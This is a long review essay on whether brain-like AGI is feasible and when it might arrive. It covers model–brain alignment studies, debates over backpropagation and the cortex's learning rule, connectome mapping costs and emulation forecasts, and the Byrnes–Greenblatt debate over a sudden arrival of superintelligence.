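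Recordings are noisy, so researchers often divide the network's score by an estimate of the best possible score, such as how well other people's scans predict a given person's. If that estimate is 0.5 and the network scores 0.4, the adjusted score is 0.8.

### Visual cortex

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise objects with neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area late in the visual pathway that helps identify objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only to classify objects predicted these neurons better than one trained directly to predict neural responses. The result was good evidence for shared principles, because the network resembled the brain without being trained on brain data.

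For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also fitted the brain better. Linsley and colleagues found that this held up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in neurons' responses. Beyond that, the fit got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on one version of ImageNet, fitted these responses only as well as a small network from 2019. The more accurate networks also relied on parts of the image that people don't find informative, such as backgrounds and watermarks.

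Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and found a plateau. With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, they fitted these curves:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

The behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects as primates. On these curves, going from 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations raises the neural score only from about 0.42 to 0.46, but the behavioural score from about 0.39 to 0.60. A network's mistakes can therefore become much more like a primate's while its internal activity hardly gets closer to the brain's.

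Raugel and colleagues compared vision models that learn without labels with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and found that larger models fitted the scans better. But the average correlation rose only from 0.096 to 0.107 as the models grew from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights, and most of the gain was in higher areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The match in the order of processing was more impressive, with early layers best predicting the brain's first responses to an image and later layers best predicting its later responses.

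The choice of layer also matters. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes the reverse task, using brain signals to work out what a person saw. It reports that larger models helped consistently only when researchers used intermediate layers instead of the last one. Layer choice can't explain the decline that Linsley and colleagues found, because they had already used each network's best-fitting layer.

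Training can reduce a network's match with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares several learning rules on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation cut the match with V1 by 90% in one pass through the data, while predictive coding and STDP kept about 70% of it. Backpropagation showed the largest gain in a higher, object-selective area, though that effect was weaker. The networks were learning labels for a small dataset, so the result may not apply to large models trained without labels. The result does show that some of the match with V1 comes from a network's layout and is there before training.

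### The brain's language areas

Language models predict activity in the human language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) followed eight models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' fit to brain activity peaked by roughly 8 billion tokens and then levelled off. This fit tracked their command of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. When the team compared the same number of units from each model, a model's size did not reliably predict its fit.

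One explanation for the plateau is that the language network deals mainly with grammar, and that other areas handle knowledge and reasoning. If so, a model could keep becoming more like the rest of the brain after it stops becoming more like the language network.

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict brain activity, using scans of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights did as well as models with up to 14 billion, though models with about 1 billion did worse. Compressing the models damaged their handling of syntax and word forms but usually left their predictions of brain activity almost as accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those predictions depend on grammar. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) points the other way. It found that models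 trained to lose their match with brain recordings did worse on linguistic tests than comparable models that kept it.

Some early scores were too high because of how researchers split the data. If neighbouring sentences from one passage go into both the fitting and test sets, a model can score well by exploiting the slow drift of brain signals. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed that a feature encoding only closeness in time beat language models on such a split. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics instead, which halved the raw scores. Even then, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones.

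Like vision models, language models match the order of processing in the brain. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models against brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook, and found that early layers best matched early responses and deeper layers best matched later ones. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) concludes that the fit between models and brains probably reflects stable information about words and their meanings more than shared computations. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposes using the word "alignment" only when a fit survives strict controls and models resemble brains the way brains resemble one another.

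### Good predictions from a different mechanism

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, makes the best-known case against these comparisons. It borrows the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has no gears.

They also describe an experiment by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who added small patches of pixels to photographs so that a patch's position indicated the type of object. A network trained on these images learned to use the patches. The team then compared it with monkey neurons by a second common method, which checks whether two systems treat the same pairs of images as similar. If the neurons respond similarly to cars and planes but differently to fruit, for example, the researchers can put the patches for cars and planes close together and the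 patch for fruit far away. With patches arranged this way, the network matched the neurons about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, even though a monkey doesn't recognise a car by a patch of pixels.

This shows that a high score can come from the wrong mechanism, but not that the usual high scores do. Bowers and colleagues use psychological experiments to argue that they do. When people see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they usually call it a cat, while many networks call it an elephant. When the top ten networks on Brain-Score were tested on images reduced to their edges, their errors agreed with people's at only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The brain data were also limited, since Brain-Score's tests for inferotemporal cortex used three monkeys and two similar sets of images.

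Other researchers published commentaries alongside the article. Wichmann (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accepts that current networks fail many psychological tests but replies that such failures are often temporary. In 2023, for instance, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that deep networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of one network does not refute the rest. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend large, flexible models as a way to study many abilities in one framework.

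In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) agree that deep networks will play an important role in modelling vision. But they reject the claim that deep networks are the best current models, and want models that explain the results of controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one feature of an image at a time.

Martin Schrimpf, who helped create Brain-Score, gave a different defence in Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025). Asked how he knew the match wasn't superficial, he said that researchers compare a model with a brain much as they would compare two brains. This doesn't answer the clock example, because a network may not share the brain's mechanism as another brain would. Experiments that control brain activity are a stronger reply. In 2024 Greta Tuckute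 and colleagues used a language model to pick unusual sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the brain's language network, and scans of new volunteers confirmed the predictions. This shows that the match holds well beyond ordinary sentences, although a very good digital clock would pass the same sort of test.

### Millidge's claim

Beren Millidge, known for his work on predictive coding, has written that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". People who share his view think the cortex and a transformer both build a general model of the world by learning to predict. They add that cells couldn't carry out textbook backpropagation, so neuroscientists might not recognise a familiar algorithm if the cortex were running it. Several other designs perform about as well as the transformer at similar scale, which suggests that architectural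 details matter less than the objective and the amount of training.

Some neuroscience supports this. A University of Oxford team has built a model in which the layers of the cortex learn to predict incoming signals without labels, and the team's leaders see the same principle in modern AI. The model is a hypothesis about the cortex that experimenters can now test.

The brain recordings support Millidge less than they first appear to, because they compare what two systems have learned, not how they learned it. Different algorithms can learn the same features. In 1982 Erkki Oja showed that a stabilised Hebbian rule makes a single neuron's weights converge to the direction in which its inputs vary most. A simple network trained by backpropagation to reconstruct its inputs from a single hidden unit finds the same direction, as does a standard matrix calculation. No one could tell from the final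 weights alone which method had produced them. The statistics of photographs and sentences may similarly lead very different algorithms to similar features.

There is fairly good evidence that deep networks have found some of the features the cortex uses, but much weaker evidence that they learn in the same way. Even if Millidge is right about many secrets of the cortex, he could be missing the one that matters most for building a better machine.

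### Hinton's view that backpropagation may be better

Hinton spent years looking for ways a brain might do something like backpropagation. By 2023 he suspected that backpropagation was better than the brain's method. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen quotes him as saying that GPT-4 may have "a much better learning algorithm than us". Hinton reasoned that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

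Digital hardware is part of his argument. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool their weight changes, so every copy gains from what the others learned. Two people can't do this because their brains are wired differently, so they have to pass on knowledge slowly through language.

The comparison favours GPT-4 because many of a person's connections serve sight, movement and other abilities that a quiz doesn't measure. Hinton had also pointed out years earlier that people have far more synapses than seconds of life. A 32-year-old has about 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion weights, on about 150 tokens per weight. Backpropagation may be better at compressing a huge amount of data into few connections, and the brain's learning rule may be better at learning a lot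 from little data.

Branwen suggests that the difference might lie in the settings rather than the algorithm. In this view, brains are enormous networks that change their connections in large steps on a small amount of varied data, which makes them bad at memorising but good at generalising. Engineers could test this by training a model with trillions of weights for relatively few steps at a high learning rate. Branwen thinks the idea is probably wrong.

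### Byrnes's view that the cortex has something else

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks deep learning doesn't yet do the main thing the cortex does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, and he expects its principle to be fairly simple. As evidence, he points out that people invented farming, science and computers with one unchanged brain design, though our ancestors needed none of these on the savannah. He adds that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone first researching how people should control it.

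Byrnes doesn't claim to know the cortex's algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but he notes that the theories disagree and have so far produced only toy simulations. If one of them were correct and complete, a computer running it should be able to do what a cortex does. He also expects that language models will never found a company and grow it into a billion-dollar business without human help, and he forecasts that AI based on the cortex's algorithm would arrive suddenly.

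His argument shows that a general learner can exist, but it gives weaker support for the claim that such a learner must differ much from deep learning. Transformers and backpropagation are also fairly simple, and one design has learned language, programming and mathematics. The missing part could also lie outside the cortex, for example in the deeper brain structures that handle reward and motivation. If so, a capable machine might look like a language model with some additions.

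### Observations that would separate these views

Continual learning is probably the best practical test. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can still use information in its current input or in saved notes, but further training tends to damage old skills unless engineers mix in old data. People keep learning for decades without being retrained on old material in this way.

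In a fair test, researchers would give a network new kinds of work for months, letting its weights change as it worked and keeping no copy of its original training data. They would then measure both its new skills and its old ones. If networks trained by backpropagation needed only modest changes to pass, Byrnes would lose one of the best reasons to expect a very different algorithm. If they kept failing and a learning rule taken from the cortex succeeded, his case would become much stronger. The networks' failure alone would be weak evidence, because the hippocampus also helps people keep old memories, and engineers may have left out something like it.

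Experimenters can also look for learning signals inside the cortex. Backpropagation sends each neuron its own error signal, whereas a broadcast reward sends every neuron the same signal. In 2023 Mark Harnett's group at MIT reported an experiment in which mice controlled a reward through the activity of a few chosen neurons, some of which had to become more active and others less. Signals in these neurons' dendrites differed according to which change each neuron needed to make, as expected if the cortex assigns credit to individual cells. This favours Millidge's side of the argument, though many algorithms other than backpropagation would also send each neuron its own signal.

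Hinton's view is the hardest to test, because it compares backpropagation with the cortex's learning rule, which nobody can yet write down. Once that rule is known, researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same data, one with each rule. They would need to do this once with as much data as a child gets and once with as much as a language model gets, since each rule might do better with a different amount.

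## What past failure implies about feasibility and timing

The more likely the attempts so far were to fail even if the idea of brain-like AGI is sound, the less their failure should lower expectations for it.

### A Bayesian reading of the record

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a brain-like route to AGI is as likely to be feasible as not. If it isn't feasible, every attempt so far was certain to fail. If it is, the attempts might still have had a 90% chance of failing, because they were early, small or aimed at something else. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

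P(feasible, given failure) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

If the probability that a biologically grounded route is feasible starts at 50%, and a feasible route would have had a 10% chance of succeeding by now, decades of failure lower that probability by less than three percentage points. The result depends heavily on the 10%. If the chance of success by now were 50%, the probability of feasibility would fall to 33%, and if it were 80%, to 17%.

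Repeated failures are weaker evidence against feasibility when they share a cause. If an approach starts with a 50% chance of being feasible, and each attempt has a 90% chance of failing even if it is, five independent attempts would all fail 59% of the time. Seeing all five fail would then lower the probability of feasibility to 37%. But if all five failed because they lacked a way to train deep layers, together they provide little more evidence than one test.

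### Which efforts were serious tests

A serious test of an idea needs a system that could have become generally capable if the idea were right. The system must be able to learn, and it needs tasks to learn from and enough computing power to make progress.

The most expensive projects barely qualify as tests of whether brain-like architectures are feasible. Blue Brain's 2015 model left out long-term synaptic changes, and IBM's cat-scale simulation wasn't given a task to perform. Spaun did perform tasks, but its designers chose its functions by hand, so its failure to learn new tasks is weak evidence about whether a brain-like learner could. LEABRA did learn, and though it was small and limited in 1996, so were networks trained by ordinary backpropagation.

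The ImageNet trials of brain-plausible learning rules were much more serious. Strictly local rules did badly on the same networks and data as backpropagation, which is good evidence that those particular rules are not enough. Numenta's record is also some evidence, since it has pursued capability for two decades with people who know the biology, though never with anything like the resources of a leading AI company. Given all these attempts, it seems fair to estimate that even a feasible route would have had an 80% to 90% chance of failing so far. Someone who initially gave feasibility a 50% chance would then lower it to between 44% and 47%.

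### What the human brain proves

If "feasible" means possible at all, few people should start at 50%, because the human brain is a physical object that has general intelligence and acquires its skills from one childhood of experience. Someone who starts at 95% for this reason ends up at about 94% after the same update.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) base the step from brains to computers on a further assumption, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute anything a physical system computes. They add that even if the thesis is true, the computation might not be practical.

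We also can't infer a date from an existence proof. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to people, and an engineer may need far less time or may get stuck. The record of failure is more informative about timing. Suppose the route is feasible, and the chance of success is either 20% or 2% per decade. Over the seven decades since the perceptron, the chance of no success would be 0.8⁷ ≈ 21% in the fast case and 0.98⁷ ≈ 87% in the slow one. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should now put 81% on the slow one. If only the two decades since 2005 included serious attempts, that figure drops to 60%. Past failure is therefore a better reason to doubt a confident early date than to doubt feasibility.

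### What each explanation predicts

If the main obstacle is a missing algorithm, the timing depends on when someone discovers it. More researchers and better experiments make that discovery more likely, but there is no trend from which to predict when it will happen.

If a shortage of compute held biologically grounded models back, they should improve steadily as computing gets cheaper. In 2015, Eliasmith wrote in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* that the hardest constraint on running models like Spaun was that computers were too slow, and that brain-like chips should soon remove it. He saw no obvious major conceptual roadblock and forecast convincing artificial minds within fifty years. Since then, spiking hardware has passed a billion neurons and GPUs have improved enormously. Spaun's successor performs 12 tasks instead of eight. The forecast period runs until 2065, but so far cheaper computing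 has helped deep learning much more than models of this kind.

If a lack of people or money is holding the field back, more funding should produce progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, which means building a software model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Brain mapping has advanced well with investment, and more funding is coming. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, to make the technology available across biology. Investment has not improved the capability of brain-based systems in the same way. The Human Brain Project's €607 million paid for atlases and software, but little of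 it went to systems that learn.

The wrong-aim view predicts that brain-like systems will keep lagging even with better algorithms, chips and budgets. It would be seriously weakened if a system built on a rule taken from the cortex beat deep learning on a broad range of difficult tasks. No system has come close to doing so, but the missing-algorithm view also predicts this, so the lag alone doesn't show which view is right.

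### From the worm to the mouse

Mapping is the part of brain emulation with the clearest trend. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of each major effort:

| Animal | Neurons | Connectomes at the level of single synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About ten whole nervous systems |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged; tracing and checking under way |
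| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | A female brain and a male's central nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex; 104 of about 16,000 cells fully checked |

The mouse volume comes from MICrONS, which published its results in 2025. The volume contains nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain but makes up only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. So far, people have corrected the tracing for only a small fraction of its cells.

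Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish work cost about $100 per neuron. At those figures, the cost has halved roughly every five years. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require the cost to halve every nine months. At the historical pace, it would reach $1 around 2060.

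The hope that costs will fall faster depends on automating proofreading, which means correcting the software's mistakes in tracing neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites the 2023 estimates behind Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. They were $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work. He now thinks that roughly five years and $100 million could be enough. His reasons are expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses; protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour; and Google's PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

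The $100 million estimate looks optimistic. Schons says proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000. Dividing that by 80 gives $12.50 per neuron, or $875 million for 70 million neurons, so his total depends on savings that nobody has yet demonstrated on a whole mouse brain. In the same essay, he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Even so, the estimate has fallen by more than a factor of ten in three years. To map a human connectome for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

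Recording living neurons is harder to scale than imaging dead brains. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons roughly 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion per second, 700 times as many. No one has recorded nearly all the neurons of any adult animal at once, and the most anyone has recorded in the worm is about half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this imbalance to last, because a dead brain can be preserved and imaged over years, while neural activity must be recorded as it happens. Modellers of larger brains will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

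### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap made numerical forecasts that can now be checked. Under the more cautious of its two price trends, $1 billion would buy the 10¹⁸ operations per second needed for a human-sized spiking network by about 2023. This was close, since about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $30,000 each, reach that speed on paper for about $450 million. The more optimistic trend, under which $1 million would buy the same speed by 2019, was badly wrong.

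The roadmap was less accurate about what would hold the field back. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely limits were computing power and money for scanning facilities, and they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate brain immediately. They mentioned the problem of working out what neurons and synapses do from a scan, but treated it as solvable with a concerted research effort. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues identified a lack of data as the more fundamental limit. They rated existing brain models, including models of the worm, on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

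The roadmap's main forecast was that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models of the cells' electrical behaviour are detailed enough, with emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. That forecast is still open, as is the claim in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) that biologically realistic insect brains could be achieved within 20 years.

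Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the date. In each of 100,000 simulated futures, emulation arrived when the slowest of its requirements did:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In Sandberg's model, half of the simulated futures in which human emulation succeeded had it by 2064, and only 2.4% had it before 2040. With a different set of historical computing prices, the median moved to 2059 and the chance before 2040 rose to 10%. *Computing cost floor soon* argues that the model has computing prices level off too early. A bigger weakness, which Sandberg acknowledges, is that its date for the neuroscience is a guess with a very wide spread. The model also assumes that the scientific problem can be solved, so its dates aren't evidence for that.

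Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or larval fish brain within three to eight years. If that works, he suggests a mouse brain model could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which extends his range almost to the end of the century. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives a bolder timeline, with a "primate connectome twin" in ten years. That is hard to reconcile with the US National Institutes of Health's programme, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033.

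These forecasts have held up better than Markram's promise of a simulated human brain within ten years. The mid-century date has barely moved since 2008, but it is still too far off to have been tested. Progress on the fly and the fish will be the best early check. If neither brain has been convincingly emulated by the mid-2030s, the dates for mice and people should move back too.

### Copying a brain and understanding its algorithm

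All of these dates are for copying a brain. Brain-like AGI needs only the brain's methods of learning and deciding, and someone who understood those methods could implement them without mapping a person's synapses.

The difference in data is enormous. A LessWrong memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that scanning a human brain would produce about 10²¹ bytes of images, from which software would extract a few petabytes of wiring data. Zador calculates that the genome could hold only a tiny fraction of the wiring, and much of the rest records what one person has learned, which a new learner wouldn't need.

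A small algorithm can still be hard to find. The equations for backpropagation fit on two lines, but decades passed before anyone used them to train a capable network. Copying the brain at least has milestones that a funder can check, such as neurons mapped and cost per neuron, whereas a search for an algorithm may show no progress until someone succeeds.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that copying a brain requires little understanding of the whole system, much as a programmer can emulate an old computer without knowing what its software is for. But copying still requires the local rules by which each part changes. According to the memo, those rules are the critical uncertainty on timescales of hours and days. Microscopes that resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so nobody can observe the same synapses at that resolution before and after an animal learns. Without the rules, the copy's connections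 would be fixed, so it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new long-term memories. A missing learning rule therefore delays both routes, although copying would only require knowing how synapses change, not why those changes produce intelligence.

### Whether deep learning makes this route redundant

The memo argues that human emulation will probably come too late to matter for the arrival of AGI, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It calculates that running one emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. With that hardware requirement, an emulation could hardly compete with purpose-built AI for ordinary intellectual work.

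This argument is strong when applied to copies of brains but much weaker when applied to their algorithms. Any AI company would value a learning rule that needed only as much data as a child gets, and could use it without copying any synapses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that emulation has different bottlenecks from machine learning, so it could continue if deep learning stalled. Even if deep learning reaches AGI first and makes the brain-like route redundant, that won't show the route was impossible.

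Capable AI is already speeding up parts of the work, as PATHFINDER's proofreading shows. Schons doubts that such gains will extend to the whole process, because chemistry and physics determine how long it takes to prepare and image tissue. The memo reaches a similar conclusion even for superintelligent AI. It estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Developing the method, testing it on mice and then scanning a person would probably take more than a year in total.

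The search for a learning algorithm has fewer physical delays. AI systems can read the neuroscience literature, propose rules and test them on ordinary networks without waiting for tissue. If the recordings needed to identify the cortex's rule already exist, these systems could make a brain-like successor to deep learning possible many years sooner. If they don't, progress will depend on new experiments on living brains, as it does now.

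## Whether brain-like AGI could arrive suddenly

Steven Byrnes thinks the search for the cortex's algorithm could look hopeless until shortly before it succeeds. He expects brain-like AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, possibly in a single training run. Superintelligence here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance disagree and expect superintelligence to develop smoothly out of language models.

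### The argument for a sudden arrival

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues roughly as follows:

1. The cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm and the main source of human intelligence.
2. The genome has to specify that algorithm, and the genome is small, so the algorithm can't be very complicated.
3. Nobody yet understands it, despite decades of work.
4. Partial versions do little that language models don't already do better.
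5. Once researchers understand the outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will supply the details.
6. The complete algorithm needs little compute. One gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system as well as to run it.
7. A small group could therefore get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence with somewhere between zero and 30 person-years of work.

Byrnes presents the numbers as guesses. He contrasts the last one with *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that he says assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch.

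He thinks getting from human level to far beyond it would be easy, because the owner of a human-level system could give it more neurons, run it faster or make a million copies that pool what they learn. The system wouldn't need to redesign itself, and if it did start improving its own algorithms, that would only shorten an already short transition.

Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. That is 50 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision common in AI training, so ten of them at full speed would need:

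2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

This is close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. The essay doesn't defend the compute estimate, which rests on his views about what the brain computes.

### Why he expects the lag

Language models become useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to do anything impressive, and that a system that got that far could keep improving with little extra work.

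In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that language models are like airplanes and brain-like AI is like a rocket. Inventing a heat tile is progress towards a spacecraft, but it doesn't improve any airplane. He worries about obscure AI research because other researchers dismiss it when it fails to improve language models.

Byrnes's forecast that brain-like AGI could arrive suddenly assumes that the cortex's algorithm performs poorly until all its parts are in place. Suppose it has five parts. If each contributes a fifth of the final performance, a system with four of them performs at 80%, and people would notice its progress before it was complete. If each missing part instead cuts performance to a tenth, four parts give 10%, three give 1%, and adding the last part multiplies performance by ten. Today's brain-like systems are weak, which fits the second case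 but would also fit a dead end, so their lag is compatible with Byrnes's forecast but doesn't support it.

### Whether partial versions would already be useful

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments on the essay. He expects developers to have a weaker, less efficient version of any new method first, and to combine it with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger computing cluster would train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Investors and governments would almost certainly notice such a system.

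Byrnes answered that imitation might get in the way. He imagined a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob says in the same situation. If Alice didn't understand Bob, the module would stop her from asking what he meant. Greenblatt replied that language models learn more from text than how to imitate it, since training on random computer code improves them in many other contexts. He added that developers would need only some way of using human data, whether or not the cortex's algorithm uses it naturally.

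The history of AlphaGo supports both men's views. The first version learned from human games before it played against itself, and it beat a world-class professional. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. Human data produced a useful system earlier, as Greenblatt would expect, but it wasn't needed for the best one.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to help, the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that were useful when they appeared. A third pointed out that this holds only for the order in which evolution added them. Engineers who take apart a modern steam engine and copy it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Byrnes answered that a part can help an animal without letting a machine do anything a language model can't. That seems right, but it weakens his case somewhat,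 because a partial version that can't beat language models could still attract money by being good at something else. He allows that an early version might earn money in robotics.

### How many ideas the cortex contains

The genome's size, about 750 megabytes, only loosely limits how many separate tricks the brain could use. The commenter who raised evolution suggested that the brain might depend on 20 innovations, each hard to find. A few might be enough for an expensive or mediocre AGI, and finding the rest could take years.

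Greenblatt adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research. Byrnes believes people overstate the brain's complexity. He also says he can't think of anything that would hold a system back after it became impressive but before it became superintelligent.

Greenblatt's candidate is efficiency. The first impressive version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for recent AI, closing that gap would take:

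ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years

In a July 2026 addition to the essay, Byrnes objects that such gains come largely from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, and so wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI. The four years are therefore only an illustration of how one ordinary bottleneck could make the arrival gradual rather than sudden.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about how much more compute a superhuman machine needs than one that matches a skilled person. Greenblatt puts a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the typical player, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above. If each tenfold increase in compute adds r standard deviations, closing that gap of 5.5 takes 10^(5.5/r) times as much compute. He estimates a factor of 30 to 300 for AlphaZero. For AI more generally, he expects r to be about 1.2 near the level of top humans, which gives a factor of about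 38,000. Multiplying Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations by that factor gives nearly 10²⁷, which is more than it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models and far more than a small group could obtain.

### Whether a large laboratory would get there first

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects the leading companies to take over any promising idea. If language models stop improving, he writes, these companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have, and progress will resume where it left off. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but mostly because companies had to scale up, and they now have the computers.

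Alexander also estimates when a new paradigm might come, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than x further years is:

P = t / (t + x)

A rule based only on the age of the last breakthrough gives a 25% chance of another within a third of that age. Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. Using deep learning instead, at 16 years old, extends that to about five years. The estimate is very rough because it uses no other information, but it overlaps with Byrnes's "probably 5 to 25 years".

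Byrnes could accept much of this and still expect a sudden arrival, because companies with spare data centres could scale a new algorithm faster than anyone scaled the transformer. If training takes only ten chips, a large company's computers are a small advantage, and any of the people now publishing small experiments could still discover the algorithm. One commenter doubts that so few chips could ever be enough, because a graphics card, however fast its arithmetic, can't move data as quickly as a brain moves signals among its connections.

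Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This scenario is narrower than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance to a broader possibility, that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress arrives before AI can fully automate AI research. He also treats the enormous investment in AI so far as two-to-one evidence for a gradual arrival, which would lower a 50% belief in a sudden one to 33%.

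### Language models since the forecast

Some critics reject the premise that language models lack the core of intelligence, mostly because neural networks and the cortex have learned similar features. Byrnes replies that their learning algorithms can still differ greatly. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language with none around them to learn from, which he says an untrained language model would never do. But in 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained small groups of artificial agents that had to cooperate, and the agents developed a simple language without any human text. The agents weren't language models and their language was tiny, but they were trained with ordinary deep learning.

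The record of 2026 is a better test. Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau. In the interview with Shapira he withdrew the word because it implies that they stop improving in every respect. He now says they will never match a human brain on some "axes". He also conceded that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would probably have underestimated how powerful they would become.

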